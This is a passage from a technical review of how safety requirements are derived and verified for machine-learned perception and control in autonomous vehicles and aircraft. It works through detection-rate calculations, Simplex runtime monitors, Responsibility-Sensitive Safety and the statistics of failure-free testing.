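The requirements become more specific at each level of the design, and at each level engineers have to argue that the new requirements preserve the intent of the ones above. For the shuttle, "do not hit anyone" might become "always be able to stop short of a person in the path". At the next level, that becomes a confirmation distance of 25.7 metres for perception and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared for the brakes. The two figures depend on each other, so an engineer who later accepts weaker brakes has to revise the perception requirement or lower the speed. SACE doesn't cover what counts as safe enough, so engineers have to make that judgement separately, including its legal and ethical aspects.

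*Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) separates the errors of understanding described earlier from the errors of decision by combining what is true, what the system believes and what it could do. This method gives eight cases for the shuttle.

| Someone in the path? | What the software believes | If the shuttle keeps going | If the shuttle brakes |
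|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Someone is there | Collision, from a bad decision | Safe, if it brakes in time |
| Yes | Nobody is there | Collision, from a missed detection | Safe by luck |
| No | Someone is there | Safe by luck | Needless stop, from a false detection |
| No | Nobody is there | Safe | Needless stop, from a bad decision |

Missed and false detections lead to requirements on the detector, and bad decisions lead to requirements on the planner. Needless stops belong in the table because a driver behind may run into a shuttle that brakes without warning. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) adapts safety analysis to perception errors of this kind.

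The number of cases grows quickly. Each true-or-false fact about the surroundings has four combinations of truth and belief, so with four possible actions, two facts give 64 cases and ten facts give more than four million. Osborne and colleagues therefore consider only facts that are relevant to the decision. For example, a shuttle about to enter a British roundabout needs to account for a cyclist to its right, but not a pedestrian 20 metres behind it. Someone has to judge which facts are relevant, and no requirement will be derived from a fact left out at this stage.

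### From the detector to the trained model

SACE does not cover individual components. The York group's companion method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), covers learned ones. Its six stages address scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with a stop-sign detector.

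They begin by asking how many signs the vehicle may miss per 1,000 miles, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of signs on those miles gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The camera's frame rate and the rule for combining detections then determine how many frames the detector has to get right. The paper gives these steps without the arithmetic and arrives at three requirements:

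- The detector must find a stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it.
- It must report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 percent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

At ten frames a second, a 1 percent limit would still allow up to 360 false detections an hour, so other software has to filter them.

To give developers something they can test, Paterson and colleagues express these requirements as a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score, from 0 to 1, combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its detections are real and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. Because the score combines these measures, a detector could reach 0.90 with very few false signs but too many missed ones. The developers therefore still have to show that a model with this score meets all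 three original requirements.

To be robust, the model has to reach the same score across ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. These ranges determine what data the team must collect. The example uses German images, so the team has to remove those of signs that British roads don't have. It also has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. Before deployment, engineers compress the model to fit the vehicle's computer, then run the tests again because compression can make the model less accurate.

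### A detection rate for the shuttle

We can derive a detection rate from the shuttle's stopping distance in much the same way. Suppose the detector can first pick out a person at 40 metres, the camera takes ten images a second, and the software confirms a person after three detections. With good brakes, the shuttle can travel another 14.3 metres before it must brake, which gives the camera time for ten images. With weak brakes, it can travel only 6.8 metres, which gives time for five. Suppose also that the shuttle may fail to confirm at most one person in 10,000 in time.

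If a miss in one image says nothing about the next, the chance of getting fewer than three detections in n images, at a detection rate r, is:

(1 − r)ⁿ + nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ + ½n(n − 1)r²(1 − r)ⁿ⁻²

Setting this equal to 1 in 10,000 gives the rate that the detector needs.

| Who brakes, and how hard | Stopping distance | Images before it is too late | Detection rate needed per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, at 6 m/s² | 25.7 m | 10 | About 79 percent |
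| Software, at 4 m/s² | 33.2 m | 5 | About 98 percent |
| Person after 2 more seconds, at 6 m/s² | 52.5 m | None | No rate is enough |

Weaker brakes alone raise the required rate from 79 to 98 percent. If a person does the braking instead, the requirement cannot be met unless the detector has a longer range or the shuttle slows down. The shuttle would have to slow to about 8.8 metres per second for the detector to have ten images again.

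Much of this depends on judgement. Someone has to choose the 1 in 10,000 figure, and the number of detections required for confirmation is a compromise. If the software waited for five detections, it would make fewer needless stops, but with weak brakes it would have to detect the person in every image to stop in time.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives requirements in a similar way for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The aircraft moves at up to 15.4 metres per second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, and the pilot needs 3 seconds to react, so stopping takes about 66 metres. The detector has to work from 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds for a decision. The design uses 12 images for each decision and confirms a sign after six detections.

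Pai starts from an aviation safety assessment that allows the system to miss 2 signs in 10,000. If misses in different images are independent, the detector can miss a sign in up to 12.4 percent of images. Pai sets the limit at 10 percent, which means a recall (the share of real objects that a detector finds) of at least 0.9. This recall is modest for a safety system, but it is acceptable here because the pilot remains the main safeguard, so the assessment rates a missing alert as a minor failure.

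### Position and accuracy

A detector that finds a person but puts them in the wrong place can still cause a collision. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) give the example of a vehicle 50 metres from a pedestrian crossing. Their sample requirements are that the model locate the relevant feature within 5 pixels and identify anyone in the area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose and throughout the expected range of lighting.

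The effect of a 5-pixel error depends on its direction. If a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels is mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, a sideways error of 5 pixels misplaces a person 50 metres away by only 25 centimetres. The person's feet appear 30 pixels below the horizon, so if the software uses their position to judge distance, an upward error of 5 pixels puts the person 60 metres away instead of 50. A laser scanner could measure the distance directly, and the pixel limit would then matter much less.

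The accuracy figure has a similar problem. Accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right, including correct reports that nobody is there. If one image in 20 contains a person, a model that never reports anyone has an accuracy of 0.95 and passes.

Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, and point out that some errors are more dangerous than others of the same kind. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less serious than reading it as 70 mph. Engineers who rely on a person as a fallback also have to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

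### The lane-centering case

The most detailed published derivation is in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). It follows one requirement down through four levels for a camera system that keeps a car centred in its lane on a US highway at 31 metres per second.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Stay within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
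| Perception | No sideways position error above 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Learned component | Limits on missed markings, false markings and how long such errors last |
| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, and a mean squared position error below 0.66 |

Precision is the share of reported markings that are real. An ordinary software requirement would be that the detector outputs the positions of lane markings whenever they are visible. Shahbeigi and colleagues reject this as insufficient because no detector is always right. They use a template that also specifies the conditions, the metric and its limit, the number of frames, the probability of failure and the confidence in the result. They record a justification for each step from one level to the next.

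The hardest step is converting 143 bad frames in a row into an accuracy figure, because the result depends on how long errors last. The derivation assumes that an error becomes 5 percent more likely with each frame, and that the chance of errors in all 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. This gives a limit of 2.7 percent of frames wrong. Multiplying together 143 probabilities, each 5 percent larger than the last, reproduces that figure, but the "probabilities" exceed 1 after about 75 frames, and other assumptions give very different answers.

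| Assumption about errors | Share of frames that may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Each frame is independent | 86 percent |
| 5 percent more likely each frame, but never above certainty | 24 percent |
| 5 percent more likely each frame, without a cap | 2.7 percent |
| Once an error starts, it lasts all 143 frames | 0.00000006 percent |

Every row uses the same safety target but a different assumption about how long the model's errors persist. Choosing between these assumptions requires measuring how long errors last in a real model.

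An error rate of 2.7 percent corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the final requirement is only 0.889, which permits about four times as many errors. Shahbeigi and colleagues attribute the difference to safeguards elsewhere in the design and to validation results, but give no calculation. Their limits on recall and precision still use the 2.7 percent. The position requirement is also weaker than it looks, because it limits the mean squared error to 0.66 square metres. That corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres that the level above allows. Because the limit applies to an average, a model could also be wrong by 2 metres in 143 of every 1,000 frames and still pass if it were accurate in the rest.

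A reader can find these problems only because the case lays out each step. But a worked case can't show that a vehicle built to the resulting numbers would be safe. The lane-centering paper reports no road tests of such a car, Pai's method specifies requirements without verifying them, and the stop-sign detector is an illustration. The people who devised a method also tend to choose its cases, though outsiders have run some tests. According to Paterson and colleagues, Borg and colleagues applied AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system and evaluated it in simulation.

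In *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) reviewed the wider literature and found few concrete methods for tracing a requirement down to a model. They write that neither SACE nor AMLAS, guidance documents on which Hawkins is the lead author, explains in detail how to structure a requirement for a learned component or judge whether that requirement is good enough.

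They also note that people label training examples inconsistently, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian is. In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81 percent of the time. A recall of 0.98 is measured against labels of this kind, so better arithmetic won't remove the difficulty.

### Correct outputs that cause harm

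So far the derivations have treated danger as a matter of errors. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, argue that accurate outputs can be dangerous too. They classify the ways a learned component can contribute to a hazard by whether its behaviour matches what developers saw in testing and whether its output is accurate:

- **Expected and accurate:** A lane detector correctly locates old markings that no longer apply, and the car follows them into the next lane.
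- **Expected with error:** Small errors in the sensor and image processing make a lane boundary seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts across it.
- **Unexpected and accurate:** A drone meets another aircraft head-on and banks left, which its training rewarded as a good way to avoid a collision. The rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right.
- **Unexpected with error:** A detector with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background.

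Raising the detector's recall would not solve the problem of old lane markings, and might make the detector better at finding them. Engineers have to change the requirement, for example by requiring the detector to distinguish current markings from old ones. Smith and colleagues expect that developers can largely prevent the expected modes through better data, training objectives and tests. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on monitors and recovery functions while the system runs.

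Paterson and colleagues describe software that supports prostate cancer diagnosis. During deployment, users found that it could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. The design-stage analysis had not included this hazard, so the team had to revisit that analysis.

### What an average leaves out

The shuttle's 98 percent figure is based on the assumption that the detector's misses are independent from one image to the next. But a person's clothing, the background and the light barely change in half a second, so a detector that misses someone in one image will probably miss them in the next. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which also pairs a learned pedestrian detector with a fixed braking rule, lists pedestrian size, clothing, lighting and weather as variations that can make such a system fail.

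Suppose that 2 percent of the people the shuttle meets wear dark clothes at night, and that the detector finds them in only 20 percent of images but finds everyone else in 99.4 percent. The average is still 97.8 percent, so the detector meets its requirement. But with weak brakes and five images, the shuttle fails to confirm about 94 percent of the people in dark clothes in time. Overall, it fails for about 1 person in 53, nearly 190 times the permitted rate.

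Pai's requirement is vulnerable in the same way. If the detector misses a sign either in all 12 images or in none, a recall of 0.9 means it misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the rate the safety objective allows. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent but argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirement, provided engineers verify the system with realistic sequences. That is reasonable as long as nobody treats the recall of 0.9 alone as sufficient evidence that the system meets the objective. To show with 95 percent confidence that the system misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 separate approaches to a sign without a miss.

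This is also why Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation. A better requirement for the shuttle would count people instead of images and apply separately in each condition that matters, such as "at night, fewer than 1 in 10,000 people in dark clothing are not confirmed in time". Shahbeigi and colleagues do part of this by dividing the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions and attaching the model's requirements to each. To keep the number of sets manageable, they leave out conditions that shouldn't affect the camera, such as air temperature.

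Even so, testing every combination of conditions separately soon becomes impractical. The six features in the stop-sign example have three or four settings each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 approaches without a failure, so testing them all would take about 52 million approaches. Many combinations are rare or impossible, and engineers can group others that affect the camera in similar ways. But a group's average failure rate can again hide a condition that the detector handles badly.

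## What proofs and probability say about monitors and backups

No team can test a pedestrian detector in every combination of conditions, so designers also rely on monitors and backup functions to keep the vehicle safe when the detector or planner is wrong. For some of these designs, engineers can prove that the vehicle stays safe whatever the main software does, if certain assumptions hold.

The classic example is the Simplex architecture from the 1990s. The wider family of such designs is now called runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates runtime assurance with a fighter aircraft whose untrusted controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten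 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The standards body ASTM International based its first standard for runtime assurance in unmanned aircraft, F3269, on the Simplex architecture. A later edition also allows other designs, such as filters that adjust a command slightly instead of replacing it.

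### The switching rule and its proof

A machine can still be obeying a safety rule when it is already too late to avoid breaking it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall but cannot brake in time. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine inside a smaller set of states than the rule allows, called the recoverable set, from which the backup function can keep it safe indefinitely.

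Suppose the shuttle is approaching a stationary obstacle, and its backup function brakes at 4 metres per second squared with no delay. A state is recoverable if the gap is at least v²/2a, which is v²/8. Ten times a second, the monitor does the following:

1. It takes the planner's proposed command and predicts where the shuttle would be a tenth of a second later.
2. If the predicted state is recoverable, it lets the command through.
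3. If not, it discards the command and applies the brakes.

At 5 metres per second, the shuttle needs 3.125 metres to stop. If the gap is 3.7 metres and the planner commands a constant speed, the predicted gap is 3.2 metres, so the monitor allows the command. At the next check the predicted gap is 2.7 metres, so the monitor brakes, and the shuttle stops 7.5 centimetres short of the obstacle.

The proof is by induction, on the assumption that the shuttle starts in a recoverable state. At each step, the monitor accepts the planner's command only after checking that the next state is recoverable. Otherwise, it applies the backup's command, which also leads to a recoverable state because engineers defined the recoverable set that way. The shuttle therefore never leaves this set, which contains no collision states.

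This argument doesn't depend on how the planner works, so developers can retrain the planner without redoing the proof. That makes the design attractive for learned software. Hobbs and colleagues still advise having some confidence in the main controller rather than relying on the monitor alone.

Real designs add a margin to the rule. A common method, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the recoverable set by the most the state can change between two checks. Designers also have to decide when to return control to the planner. If the monitor returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the shuttle may alternate between braking and accelerating, which wears the brakes and alarms the passengers. Some systems therefore stay with the backup until they meet a separate release condition.

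It may be impossible to compute a complicated machine's whole recoverable set in advance. In that case, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends in a safe state, such as a standstill. Auto GCAS works this way. The prediction gets less accurate the longer the manoeuvre takes.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the proof that the backup is safe. The backup proposes a complete escape plan, and the monitor lets the main controller act only if the plan passes. If a new plan fails, the machine follows the last one that passed. In one case study, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands to groups of simulated F-16s, but the design provably prevented collisions. The design shifts the safety requirement from the backup to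 the monitor and the model it uses for predictions.

A cautious recoverable set also limits what the main software may do. If engineers can prove only that the shuttle recovers from gaps above 10 metres, the monitor will brake for obstacles that the planner could have passed safely. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to loosen this limit for mobile robots by building the set from current conditions and choosing among several backup controllers.

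### Each premise is a requirement on some part

The proof assumes that the shuttle measures the gap correctly, that its model of braking is right, that the brakes work, and that they respond without extra delay. In the example above, the monitor brakes when it measures the gap as 3.2 metres. The table shows how fast the shuttle would hit the obstacle if one of these assumptions were false at that point.

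| Premise | Part that has to make it true | Example of a failure | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted sensing | Range sensor | It reads half a metre too far | 1.8 m/s |
| Correct model of the machine | Whatever estimates tyre grip | A wet road halves the deceleration | 3.5 m/s |
| Bounded delay | Computer, network and brake controller | The brakes engage half a second late | 4.4 m/s |
| Working actuators | Brakes | They do not respond | 5 m/s |

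The monitor has therefore moved the safety requirement from the planner to the range sensor, the grip estimate, the computer and the brakes. This is usually a good trade, because those parts are easier to verify than a learned planner. The grip estimate is the weakest of the four, since grip can change faster than the shuttle can measure it.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the main controller. If the planner, monitor and backup run on one computer and it crashes, all three stop. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with contracts that state what each component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For the shuttle, the monitor's contract would assume that the range error stays below some limit, and the sensor's contract would have to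 guarantee it. If no contract guarantees an assumption, engineers have found a requirement that has not been assigned to any component.

Some premises can change during a trip, so the vehicle has to keep checking them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide the monitor into an environmental guard, a health guard and a behaviour guard in their safety-case templates for a British defence laboratory. Only the behaviour guard resembles the monitor in the proof. The other two are needed because the vehicle might leave its intended conditions or a component might degrade. Auto GCAS needs a similar check, because a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

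Backups can also conflict. Suppose one keeps a drone from hitting the ground and another keeps it inside a permitted area. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, so it may leave the permitted area to avoid the ground. Even if the proof for each backup is sound, someone must separately justify the order of priority.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

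The obstacle in the shuttle example stood still, but other road users move, and no braking distance protects a vehicle from every possible move. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a way to prove safety under limited assumptions about other people. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calls it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They observe that a car boxed in on a motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it. Their goal is that the automated car never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others.

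RSS turns five rules of ordinary driving into mathematics: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. For the first of these rules, the minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it then brakes at a rate of at least b. B is the assumed maximum braking rate of the front car. A negative result counts as zero.

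Suppose the shuttle follows a bus and both travel at 13.4 metres per second. The shuttle takes 0.8 seconds to respond, may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared in that time, and then brakes at 6. If it assumes that the bus brakes at no more than 8, it has to stay 18.9 metres behind. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following distances.

| Assumption | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 18.9 m |
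| The bus may brake at 10 m/s² | 21.1 m |
| The bus may stop dead | 30.1 m |
| The shuttle's worn brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 28.3 m |

When the distance becomes too short, the shuttle must make the "proper response", which is to stop accelerating within the response time and then brake at b or harder. The proof again works by induction. Two cars can collide only after the distance has become unsafe. At that moment the shuttle starts the proper response, and the formula leaves just enough room to complete it. The shuttle then either regains a safe distance or stops, and the same argument applies again.

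*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) explains how RSS fits into the Simplex architecture. The minimum distance defines the recoverable set, and the proper response is the backup. RSS differs in its premises, which also include how people outside the vehicle behave. If the bus brakes at 10 metres per second squared when the shuttle's minimum distance is based on a maximum of 8, the shuttle may hit the bus at about 5 metres per second, even though all the shuttle's own parts worked.

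### Objections to RSS, and the replies

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found a gap in the formula itself. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so it can miss a crash while both are still braking. Suppose a car at 20 metres per second approaches one at 10. The faster car takes half a second to respond, without accelerating, and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared, while the car ahead can brake at only 2. The formula requires a gap of 10 metres. But the faster car closes 15.3 metres before the two speeds match, so from 10 metres it would hit the other car, even though its calculated stopping point is no farther ahead than the other car's. The original proof excludes this case by assuming that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues add a second check that covers it.

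Their other objection, which is harder to fix, is that nobody knows the values to put in the formula. Grip depends on the tyres and the surface, a downhill slope lengthens the stop, and turning uses some of the grip needed for braking. The shuttle's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The vehicle ahead may have better tyres than its manufacturer fitted, and the strength of its driver's leg also matters. Conditions can also change after the shuttle has chosen its distance. If it keeps exactly 18.9 metres on a dry road and both vehicles then reach ice, it may be unable to stop in time even though it followed the rule throughout.

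Setting every value to its worst case would restore the proof, but a car that always allowed for an icy hill would be useless on a dry road. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this trade-off. They argue that regulators should set the values, because they express what a driver may reasonably assume about others, and that the values can differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

Koopman and colleagues instead propose dividing the operational design domain into many small sets of conditions, such as "flat, dry, good brakes", with fixed limits in each. Engineers can then prove the rule within each set, and the only remaining uncertainty is which set the vehicle is in. This is useful to engineers because it tells them what they need from the grip and slope estimates. It doesn't solve the problem of black ice, since the proof doesn't apply if the vehicle has chosen the wrong set.

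Formal proofs have since strengthened the mathematics. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) verifies the rules for cars moving in the same direction and for cars moving towards each other. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the method's logic, notes that proper responses may be harsh because they put safety before comfort. It also mentions a "no comet" assumption, that nothing outside the two vehicles affects the scenario. More careful proofs make such assumptions explicit but do not show that they hold.

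### How many failure-free hours a low rate needs

Engineers could avoid all these premises by driving the finished vehicle long enough to show that it is safe, but this would take many hours. If a vehicle has a chance p of a fatal crash in each hour, the chance of n hours without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a team needs that chance to be 5 percent or less, which takes about 3/p hours without a fatal crash.

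Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers have about one fatal crash per million hours of driving, and argue that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer.

| Rate to demonstrate | Hours without a fatal crash | Miles at 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 90 million |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 90 billion |

Their own figure for the stricter target is 30 billion miles, which is too low because they count only 1/p hours. A vehicle that only just missed the target would still have a 37 percent chance of driving that long without a fatal crash. A fleet of 10,000 shuttles, each running 3,000 hours a year, would take a century to reach the required 3 billion hours. One fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A change to the planning software would restart the count, because nobody could be sure that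 the old hours still applied.

Testing a planner in simulation avoids driving on real roads, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator that predicts crashes accurately for one version of the planner may not do so for the next, if the new version does something odd that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't model.

In aviation, the target of one failure in a billion hours is the result of an allocation, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. Suppose each aircraft has ten systems, each with ten potentially catastrophic failures. For the fleet to get through its life without any of them, each failure may occur no more than about once in a billion hours. No airline could test for that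 rate directly. Littlewood and Rushby consider testing credible down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act.

The reduction in testing is a strong reason to divide a safety requirement between components. Showing that a system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10 million takes about 30 million demands without a failure. If engineers can split that requirement into a detector that fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and a monitor that misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures, the separate tests take only about 30,000 and 3,000 demands. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim a similar saving for two independent sensing systems, from a billion hours of data to about 100,000. If each system errs dangerously in one hour in 32,000, the chance that both err in the same hour is about one in a billion, and each needs roughly 95,000 hours of testing. This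 calculation holds only if the two systems' errors are independent.

### When the detector and the monitor fail together

If the monitor's misses have nothing to do with the detector's, the chance that both fail on one demand is 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10 million. Now suppose that a tenth of the detector's failures happen in conditions that also blind the monitor, such as dense fog. The monitor misses all of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest:

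1/10,000 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 1/100,000

The vehicle's probability of failure is now a hundred times the simple product. A better monitor barely helps, because even one that caught every failure outside the fog would leave that probability at 1 in 100,000.

| Share of detector failures that also blind the monitor | Chance that both fail on a demand |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.1 percent | 1 in 5 million |
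| 1 percent | About 1 in 900,000 |
| 10 percent | About 1 in 100,000 |

To stay within a factor of two of the simple product, the engineers must show that at most 1 detector failure in 1,000 also makes the monitor fail. They could collect real detector failures and count how many the monitor missed. But they would need about 1,500 failures, all caught, to show with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than 2 in 1,000. At one failure per 10,000 demands, that takes 15 million demands, as many as demonstrating the combined rate directly, so splitting the requirement no longer reduces the testing. Engineers can inject artificial failures to speed up the test, but these may not resemble the real ones.

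Two channels can fail together even if different teams built them and neither affects the other. Suppose fog covers 1 percent of demands, and each channel independently fails one time in ten in fog and never otherwise. Both then fail on one foggy demand in a hundred, or 1 in 10,000 demands overall. Multiplying their individual failure rates of 1 in 1,000 would give a joint rate of 1 in a million, which is 100 times too low. Littlewood and Rushby trace the idea to earlier models of software in which some demands are harder than others for everyone. Experiments with separately written programs also showed that engineers cannot assume independent failures. Diversity may still help a great deal. Littlewood and Rushby report that Airbus flight controls use it and had apparently had no critical failure where it applied. But engineers cannot derive a failure probability for a new shuttle from that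 kind of experience.

Retraining learned software changes which failures remain. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, therefore call it "illusory" to measure the monitor once and multiply its miss rate by each new controller's failure rate. Suppose a controller creates 100 dangerous situations per million kilometres, and the monitor prevents 90 of the crashes, leaving 10. Further training cuts the dangerous situations to 20, but the ones that disappear are mostly those the monitor handled well. If the monitor now prevents only 8 crashes, 12 remain, so the vehicle crashes more often even though the controller alone is five times safer. Terrosi and colleagues found in simulation that training the controller can make the monitor less effective.

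### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is legitimate. The case came from the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody could plausibly claim it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its design might have no faults.

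Let p_A be the chance that the complex channel fails on a demand, and p_B the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. The chance of a system failure is then at most p_A × p_B.

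This multiplication is valid where the earlier one was not, because p_B describes the design as a whole and not how it performs on a particular demand. A foggy demand makes the complex channel more likely to fail, but cannot make a perfect design imperfect. The bound has several conditions:

- Either channel can reach the safe state by itself, and the two share very little machinery.
- "Perfect" means that the channel never violates the real safety requirement. A proof that it matches its written specification is good evidence, but the specification may be wrong.
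- The channel is simple enough to support the claim. For software with extensive formal verification, Littlewood and Rushby find values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.
- It has never failed in final testing. A single failure destroys the claim.

Assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and their doubts about them may be connected. For instance, a failure of the complex channel might be a sign that the developers misunderstood the requirements for both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which makes the bound C + p_A × p_B. If C is 1 in 100,000, p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the bound is about 1 in 50,000. Reducing both p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 would make their product 1 in 100 million, but the bound would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

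Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) treat these doubts differently in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*. Littlewood and Rushby sum up the approach as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95 percent confident that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 percent confident of the same for p_B, they can be 85 percent confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million.

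The bound is of little use for a learned monitor. A monitor known to miss 1 failure in 1,000 is certainly imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is just the detector's own rate of 1 in 10,000. The bound suits a short program that brakes whenever a measured distance falls below a limit. Even then, perfection covers only the program, so the shuttle will drive on if the laser scanner fails to register a person in dark clothing. Littlewood and Rushby say that the match between the monitored signal and the real danger varies from case to case, so engineers have to measure it as a reliability.

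Littlewood and Rushby's version for a monitored system adds a term for failures of parts the two channels share. Suppose the main channel becomes dangerous once in 10,000 hours, the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, and a shared sensor causes an undetected failure once in a million hours. The combined rate is at most 1.1 per million hours, and the shared sensor accounts for about 91% of that bound. Littlewood and Rushby see their result as supporting the aviation practice, which Fenn and colleagues describe, of pairing a level A monitor with a level C function.

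### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that always brakes never misses a pedestrian, so a low miss rate means little without the false alarm rate. Suppose the shuttle's monitor checks the path ten times a second and wrongly brakes on one check in a million. At 36,000 checks an hour, it makes a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If one stop in 10,000 injures someone, these stops cause an injury about every 280,000 hours.

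Littlewood and Rushby therefore add the risk from missed failures to the risk from false alarms, where each risk is the rate of such events times the harm from each one. How to balance the two depends on the machine. A lift door can reopen whenever something might be in the way, because passengers lose only a few seconds and can take the stairs. In a fighter aircraft, a needless pull-up interrupts the mission, and one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false activation would lead pilots to switch the system off, which would remove its protection altogether.

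The developers of Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. To decide what counted as interference, they had pilots dive towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, they set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. An activation within those 1.5 seconds did not count as interference, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

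A monitor can also interfere in an emergency while working exactly as specified. On 12 May 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data from a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main instrument displays for a while. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a monitor that met its specification perfectly would not have helped, because the designers had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to detect.

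### Whether the monitor should have its own sensors

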